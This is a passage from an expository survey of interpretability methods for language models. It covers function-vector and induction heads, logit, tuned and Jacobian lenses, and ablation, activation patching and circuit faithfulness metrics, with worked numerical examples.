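Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model do the task without any examples. Across six tasks, on questions the models could answer when given ten examples, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

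Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score and found no overlap between the two sets in seven models and 5 to 15% overlap in the other five. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly by function-vector score.

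This correlation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads without regard to overlap, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. Ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

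Yin and Steinhardt also repeated the experiment with Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. So the two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they selected those heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. However, they used separate tasks for selecting the heads and for testing them.

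Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached a different conclusion. When they ablated a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that score high on both measures. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it on those two models.

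### Whether one kind of head depends on the other

In the seven Pythia models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied.

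If induction is a necessary first step, preventing it should also prevent few-shot learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss that did not reward copying. When a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the context, they left the second token of the later pair out of the loss, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

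Without the copying reward, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model, and there was no abrupt change. As a control, the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random. Early in training, the control model repeated sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the model without the copying reward.

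The model could still learn from few-shot examples, averaging 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks that copying can't solve, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed. These results are strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need the abrupt change, but weaker evidence that induction plays no role, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it. Accuracy was also low on many of the tasks, and the main comparison used one training run per condition.

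Models also form fewer induction heads when a separate module does the copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models of 1.7 billion parameters with such a module had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers usually find a head by choosing a task and then name the head after what it does on that task. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, warn that their labels describe a head's role on the prompt they studied and probably won't hold in general. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool to check such labels. It shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text and which features on the query and key sides account for the attention. They used it on four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an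 Anthropic model.

The first is an induction head that matches sounds. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies a word. The features involved represent an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match opposites or words across languages. Their version of the induction score averages over ordinary text but counts only exact repeats of a token, so it misses this kind of matching.

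The second head was already known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also does two unrelated things. The tokenizer splits a year like 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the researchers are fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct. They have not yet done the more direct test of splitting the head into three and checking that the parts together reproduce the original.

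An attention head can have several behaviours without superposition, because it can write in many directions and use a different one for each behaviour. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them.

Kamath and colleagues had found the third head on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its letter. Their account was supported by a test in which they weakened a "correct answer" feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one. But none of the ordinary texts on which the head is most active contains a multiple-choice question. The head also helps to label the sentiment of a sentence and to follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case it seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. The features that mark relevance in these cases are almost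 unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore guess that the head performs one general function, but they aren't sure because they have no description precise enough to check against every example.

The fourth head attends to the item that doesn't belong. When a list of countries said to be in Europe includes Zambia, the head attends from "Europe" to "Zambia". The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happens because a country's query vector points away from the key vectors of its own cities (mean cosine similarity −0.47) and is nearly orthogonal to those of other cities (+0.01).

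This result covers only part of what the head does. The head is also active on many ordinary texts that have no odd item out, including some that don't mention places at all. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08, as the account predicts. But with the other African countries in its place, the median was only 0.27, so being foreign to Zambia can't fully explain the original 0.87.

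Studying a head on broader text can also show that behaviors with separate labels are the same. On prompts like the "Mary" one, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the right name, which looks like a mistake. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on text like GPT-2's training data. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. This is much stronger evidence for a label than a set of matching examples, because it also counts the cases that don't fit.

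### What attention patterns leave open

A head can have a clear attention pattern without being necessary to the model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small models. Ablating the single top head clearly reduced copying in three of them, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 models, possibly because other heads in those models can do the same job. Ablating the MLP layer next to the head did at least as much damage as ablating the head.

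A head's patterns on existing text can also make its rule look broader than it is. When Luger and colleagues inserted each year into the same prompt, the line-width head attended strongly only up to 1986, although it had seemed from the examples to handle every year from 1000 to 1999.

Ablation can show that a head with several functions matters without showing which function is responsible, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out. Removing the line-width head would disrupt the model's handling of years, split words and line breaks at once. Changing one country in a prompt, or one feature on one answer, is more selective because it tests a single reason for the head's attention and leaves its other behaviours in place.

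## Decoding the model's prediction at each layer

A lens converts the residual stream vector at one position, after any layer, into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers can follow a prediction as it changes from layer to layer. Attention patterns show which positions a head takes information from, but not what the residual stream holds afterwards. Researchers have to interpret a lens's results carefully because it always returns a list of tokens, even from information that the later layers never use.

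### The logit lens

The simplest lens, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate vector. Let $x^l$ be the residual stream after layer $l$, written as a column, and let $u^k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to it. The model's real output and the lens are then

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(x^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} u^k\Big), \qquad \text{LogitLens}(x^l) = W_U\,\text{norm}(x^l)$$

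The lens decodes layer $l$ as if the remaining layers added nothing. Apart from the normalisation, its output is the sum of the direct contributions from the embedding and every layer up to $l$.

Suppose a model with three layers has to continue "The capital of France is", and its vocabulary contains only "the", "Paris" and "Rome". To keep the arithmetic short, the residual stream has three numbers, which are the logits for these words, and there is no normalisation.

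| After | Layer adds | Running vector | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | 2, 0, 0 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Layer 1 | 0, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Layer 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 2, 5, 3 | 4% | 84% | 11% |
| Layer 3 | −1, 1, −1 | 1, 6, 2 | 1% | 98% | 2% |

The lens suggests that layer 1 brings in the names of capitals and layer 2 picks the French one. However, if layer 3 subtracts 1 from the logit of "the" on every prompt, the lens overstates "the" at every earlier stage. Correcting for this would lower the probability of "the" after layer 2 from 4% to 1.6%. The lens would be more misleading if layer 1 stored its evidence for "Paris" in the slot that the unembedding matrix maps to "Rome", and layer 2 moved it to the "Paris" slot. The model's answer would be the same, but the lens would show "Rome" after layer 1.

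In GPT-2, the decoded predictions get closer to the final one fairly steadily, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average output over many texts differs from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

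### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer before decoding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l\, x^l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ makes up for whatever the remaining layers add on average, like the constant −1 in the example. The matrix $A_l$ translates from the coordinates of layer $l$ to those of the last layer, so it could move the evidence for "Paris" out of the wrong slot. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise

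$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens},l}\big)\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the lens's distribution is from the model's final one. This takes only 250 training steps per layer, and a full set of lenses takes under an hour on eight GPUs. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, and it had much less bias.

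A trained map may add information of its own. The lens is trained to match the model's output, not the true next token, so it isn't rewarded for using facts that the model lacks. But it can still learn to do some of the later layers' computation. If a vector encodes "France" and "capital", and the model usually goes on to output "Paris", a linear map can learn to output "Paris" at a layer before the model has retrieved it.

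Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that affect the lens's prediction most, then replaced the model's activity along each direction with its average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second test, they swapped in activity from unrelated text along the ten most important directions. The lens's prediction and the model's tended to change in similar ways, more so in later layers.

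So the lens probably doesn't rely on directions that the model ignores. However, this doesn't show that the model has already computed the token that the lens outputs. In the example above, the "France" direction matters to both the lens and the model, so it would pass the first test even though the lens outputs the token before the model has computed it.

### Early guesses and later revisions

The guess-then-refine account of how predictions develop relies mostly on tuned lenses. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the top token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, but these tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early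 choices had changed by the last layer, and when the first layer's top token was a rare one, it almost always changed.

It's less clear that the tokens decoded from early layers are the model's guesses. If a vector contains almost no information about the next token, the best a lens can do is give every prompt the same average distribution. "The" might have a probability of only 5% in that distribution and still rank first every time.

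There is some evidence that early tuned lenses do this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first third of the layers, the matrix $A_l$ had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_l$ alone, which is the same for every prompt.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether common tokens dominate the early layers only because they appear so often in the lens's training data. They cut the training updates for the most common token by a factor of 1,000, and it still dominated, so a simple training imbalance is unlikely to be the cause. The model may actively promote common words, but the result is also consistent with early vectors that contain little information about the next word. The researchers attribute the pattern to the lack of context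 in early layers.

Their account of multiple-choice questions has better support, because they also tested it without a lens. In the tuned lens's predictions, the permitted answers (A, B, C and D, for example) reach the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the model chooses between them in the second half. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a question with lettered answers, but replaced the vector at the last position with one from a question about whether a review is positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a late layer. The switch came at about the depth where the permitted answers had reached the top ranks in the lens's predictions.

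The same researchers found that models need more layers to predict some kinds of word than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. This comparison somewhat favours determiners, because a default prediction of "the" is sometimes right by luck. The ordering was similar when the researchers counted only the last time a word rose to the top, so luck can't explain all of it. For facts with three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the first token is in the text, the rest are easier to predict.

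### Whether harder predictions take more layers

Prediction depth is the layer after which the top token stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to each question. On all 11 tasks, questions the model learned later tended to have greater prediction depth, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. When they measured prediction depth with the logit lens instead, two of the 11 correlations were negative.

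Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, examined whether models use more layers when they are unsure of an answer. They tested five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets, using wrong answers as a sign of uncertainty, and plotted the average probability of the model's chosen answer at each layer. The curves for right and wrong answers rose sharply at the same layers, though the curve for wrong answers levelled off at a lower probability. Wrong answers tended to have slightly greater prediction depth. Of 85 correlations, 81 were positive, but most were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5.

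Prediction depth is not very useful for spotting wrong answers. This result is weaker evidence about the model's uncertainty, because a model can be wrong with confidence or right by luck. The tuned lens may also hide differences, since it is trained to reach the final answer early.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty better in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. They generated short family stories that end with a gap, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", to be filled with one word like "daughter". To find the answer, a model has to combine a chain of 2 to 10 relationships. The researchers chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each layer was to a readable answer, not what later processing would produce from it.

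In 29 pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters, family words became decodable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of the chain's length. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains.

They also changed one relationship in a story, restored the original vector at a single layer and position, and measured how far the model returned to its original answer. In longer stories, restoring the vector at the changed word stopped working at an earlier layer, because the information had already moved to other positions. The information also tended to reach the last position at an earlier layer, but this didn't hold for stories with a wider variety of relationships. The evidence for pretrained models is therefore limited, though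 they seem to use more layers to move information between positions when the chain is long.

Finetuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task gave clearer results. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights, answers to longer stories became decodable in later layers, as expected if the models worked through the chain layer by layer. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than any in training. Models given only small updates to their attention matrices kept their language ability and handled longer stories. In these models, the lens showed no difference in depth between short and long chains, because a lens on the last position can't detect work done elsewhere in the text. Patching showed that long chains took more layers to move information between positions.

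An answer that can be decoded from a model's middle layers may not appear in its output. On 10-step stories, the logit lens found the right answer in Phi-4-Reasoning's intermediate layers up to 50% of the time. At the final layer, accuracy fell to 10%, and the top token was often a blank line of underscores. The researchers suspect that the model's later training had taught it to expect a different prompt format.

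### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns which outputs tend to follow a given vector. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed at Anthropic, instead measures what happens to the output when one changes the vector slightly. For one prompt, the derivative of the final vector at position $t'$ with respect to the vector at layer $l$ and position $t$ is a matrix, called the Jacobian. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions $t$, over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 prompts:

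$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^l_t}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(x^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\, x^l)\big)$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging matters because a single prompt's Jacobian also reflects that prompt's particular task. After "The capital of France is", a small change along the "France" direction might raise the logit of "Paris". In most other texts it would not, so averaging should leave mainly the direction's effect of making the model more likely to say "France", now or later in the text.

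The lenses differ on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. For a question whose answer is "red", which the model has to reach by way of Mars, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens shows meaningless fragments until 58% of the way through the model. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% onwards and mostly misses Mars. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top rank in the order of the calculation.

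Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found the most steps in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was small in two sets and substantial in the other four, and the tuned lens came last overall. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's final output, and the J-lens was worst through most of the layers. A lens can predict the output well because it skips the intermediate steps.

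The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the J-lens finds. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that the lens associates with it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the residual stream contained and swapped the two amounts, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

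Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This makes it much more likely that the model computes the intermediate step and then uses it. An alternative explanation is that the "spider" vector already contains some "8". Similarly, "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for French things, so the model wouldn't need to find the country first. In that case, both swaps should work at the same layers.

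### J-space and what happens without it

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of them can generally produce any vector at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space more narrowly, as the vectors one can build by adding together a few of them:

$$\Big\{\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| = k,\; c_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$ and $k$ is usually no more than 25. This part of the residual stream accounts for less than 10% of its variance. It contains little in the first third of the layers, then mostly concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers the next token. The researchers don't know whether the early layers really lack such content or the lens just can't read it there.

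J-space is small but has a large effect on multi-step answers. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for the intermediate step without using the lens and split it into parts inside and outside J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the outside part, though the inside part carried only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. The outside part's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space activity fixed, so most of its effect had passed through J-space in later layers.

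They then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They left in the vectors for any token among the unmodified model's ten most likely outputs, so as to disrupt reasoning and not the final choice of word. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, deciphering simple codes and open trivia questions also fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

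Performance barely changed on sentiment classification, judging grammar, finding an answer within a passage, picking the odd one out and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Performance on school maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning uses J-space and that more automatic processing doesn't need it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the intervention mainly harms tasks in which the model has to produce new words. Most of the impaired tasks require this, while in most of the unaffected ones the prompt already contains the answer or the set of possible answers. Trivia and multiple-choice questions both require factual knowledge, for example, but only performance on trivia fell. J-lens vectors are by construction the directions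 that make particular words more likely, and sparing the most likely next tokens doesn't protect words that the model needs later. Interventions on long outputs are therefore harder to interpret than the spider example, where a single swap is expected to produce a specific new answer.

The J-lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, and the researchers couldn't make sense of some of its top tokens. Averaging over unrelated prompts gives only a rough direction for each concept, so removing that direction may leave part of the concept in place and disturb something else. These limits make the J-lens better for suggesting what a model might be computing than for confirming it. The lens also doesn't show which heads and MLP layers carry out the computation whose contents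 it identifies.

### Decodable but not used

Even when a lens correctly shows that a concept is present, the model may not be using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. Replacing the Spanish vector with the French one changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was about equally visible through the lens in both tasks.

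*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) measured this gap in the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B. Each passage came with several instructions. One required the model to identify the passage's language and look it up in a table, and another was a yes/no question for which the language was irrelevant. The model was 94% accurate on both. A single linear map, trained on the residual stream at the last position, could identify the language under every instruction. It was right 57.5% of the time even when the language was irrelevant, compared with at most 9% for maps trained on shuffled labels. The J-lens showed the language more clearly when the task required it.

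To find where this visibility came from, Mazaheri patched in activity from passages in other languages. Patching at layer 39 changed the lens output at least 17 times as much as patching anywhere below the middle layers. Most of the effect came from attention, which brought the information to the last position. Attention at this layer brought in about one sixteenth as much when the language was irrelevant.

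But how much a component changed the lens output was still a poor guide to how much it affected the model's answer. Three components changed the lens output by amounts within 12% of each other, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

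## Testing components by ablation and patching

To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers change the component's output and see what happens to the answer. They have to decide what to replace the output with, how far the change should spread through the model, and how to score the answer. Each decision can affect which components look important.

### Three kinds of ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gives noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. Removing that constant can disrupt them even if the head contributes nothing to the task. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts, and counterfactual ablation (also called resample ablation) replaces it with the component's output on a counterfactual prompt.

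Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the right name comes first in the sentence and 4 when it comes second. On a prompt where the right name comes first, zero ablation changes the 6 to 0, mean ablation changes it to 5, and counterfactual ablation changes it to 4. Mean ablation removes the information about position, and counterfactual ablation replaces it with the false information that the right name comes second. Zero ablation removes both the information about position and the baseline of 5 common to every prompt.

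The choice of prompts for the average matters too. For the "Mary" task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. One name occurs twice in every original sentence, so an average over those sentences would have preserved this information, which the model needs to solve the task.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching compares three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the example of a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then runs it on the corrupted prompt again with one component's clean activation put back. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

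$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch, the effect is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 50%, so the patch restores half of what the corruption removed. The effects of separate patches don't have to add up to 100%. Two other components might restore 80% each, so a 50% effect doesn't mean that the component contributes half of the total.

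One can also insert a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is the same as counterfactual ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions answer different questions. Restoring a clean activation ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Inserting a corrupted one ("noising") tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

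| How C works | Restoring a clean activation has an effect at | Inserting a corrupted activation has an effect at |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs only one of A and B | A, B and C | C only |

A component may belong to the circuit even if patching it in one direction has no effect. This can happen because, in real models, a late head may need an earlier head's output as well as its own input, and some heads take over when researchers disable others.

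Sufficiency is also limited evidence, because a successful patch in a late layer may show only that the answer is already present there. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head's output does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

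### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a head can affect every later component that reads its output. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections. In Wang and colleagues' version, the model runs on the original prompt, but selected receivers get the output the head produced on a counterfactual prompt. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, they change only what reaches the logits without passing through another head. To measure its effect through a later head, they change only what reaches, for example, that head's query, and let the model recompute everything after it.

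Suppose patching a head everywhere lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, while patching only its path to the logits lowers it to 2.9. Nearly all of the head's effect is then indirect. Path patching can also show whether head A influences the answer only through head B, or influences it directly while B boosts or dampens the result. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two cases, as Heimersheim and Nanda note.

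Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A model with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ computes $x + f_0(x) + f_1(x + f_0(x))$. They give each path from input to output its own copy of the input:

$$x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

The copies on paths that are important under the hypothesis receive the real text, and the other copies receive unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

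One test of the standard account of induction heads used a two-layer model without MLP layers. In that account, the only first-layer head involved is the previous-token head. Keeping only the paths in the account explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through which other first-layer heads pass along the same tokens raised this to 48.6%. The measure is demanding because it counts the size of the error on every token, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Even so, the standard account clearly leaves out much of the information these heads use.

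### Changing the metric or the prompt

The patch in the earlier example restored half of the lost logit difference. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 95% on the clean prompt, 27% on the corrupted prompt and 73% after the patch. The same patch therefore restores 68% of the lost probability and all of the lost accuracy, because "Paris" is again the more likely answer.

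Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, since it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda looked for such heads in GPT-2 small with prompts like the "Mary" one, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" to make the corrupted prompt. "Mary" then had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching head 11.10, which lowers the right name's logit, reduced the probability by 0.022, too little to meet their detection threshold. When they instead replaced all three names with random ones, the probability before patching was 0.0005, and the metric missed both this head and head 10.7, which has the same effect. The logit difference still detected both.

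Both papers recommend the logit difference, which is also unaffected by components that raise all names equally. But it can also give false positives. In the corrupted run, the wrong answer usually has the higher logit, so a patch that damages the model can bring the two logits closer together. In the numerical example, moving the difference from −1 to 0 would count as restoring 25%, although the model would only be giving both cities the same logit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics.

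The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much, because patching can only locate what differs between the two prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that identify the person, but not components that establish that the answer should be a country. Zhang and Nanda found this effect when they tested for the three heads that copy the right name to the output. They detected at most one of the three when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every version of the method detected all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

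Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing a word with adding random noise to its embedding, the method used in early work on where models store facts. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak of importance in the middle MLP layers that was two to five times as high as the peak with replaced words. Noise may exaggerate such peaks because it puts the model in a state that never occurs on real text. On clean prompts like the "Mary" one, the heads that copy the right name put 0.58 of their attention on it. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend in the same way to "John", which was now the right name. Adding noise left their attention split between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the output of the earlier heads that direct their attention then brought back the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative,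 and noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. The evidence is still a good reason to prefer real prompts when suitable ones exist.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Once researchers have assembled a circuit, they test it by ablating everything else. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives the usual score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

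Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all its components ablated using a counterfactual prompt. If the full model scores 3, the fully ablated model scores −1 and the circuit scores 2.6, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9.

The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that lower $m(C)$. If leaving them out raises $m(C)$ to 3.4, faithfulness is 1.1. The score can fall below 0 if the circuit keeps such heads and leaves out the ones that raise $m(C)$. Omissions can also cancel each other, so a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones could get a perfect score. Measuring the divergence between the two models' full output distributions avoids this, but also penalises differences irrelevant to the task.

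Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria because a faithful circuit may be missing parts. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. Each is perfectly faithful, but neither is the whole explanation. A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model when one removes the same components from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(\text{full} \setminus K)|$$

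should be small. In the example, let $C$ be the first of the two circuits and remove all of it. Nothing remains in $C$, but the full model still does the task using the second circuit, so the gap is large.

Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least some situation. There must be a set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

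is large. A component with a perfect backup passes, because removing it has a large effect once the backup is in $K$. Completeness is much harder to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample and search for the worst cases.

### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven earlier circuit studies used the same method. They then retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the "Mary" task. The original score, 87% of the full model's logit difference, came from mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. Ablating the connections between components instead gave much higher scores, while using counterfactual activations or ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Ablating separate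 connections at particular positions, which best matched the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

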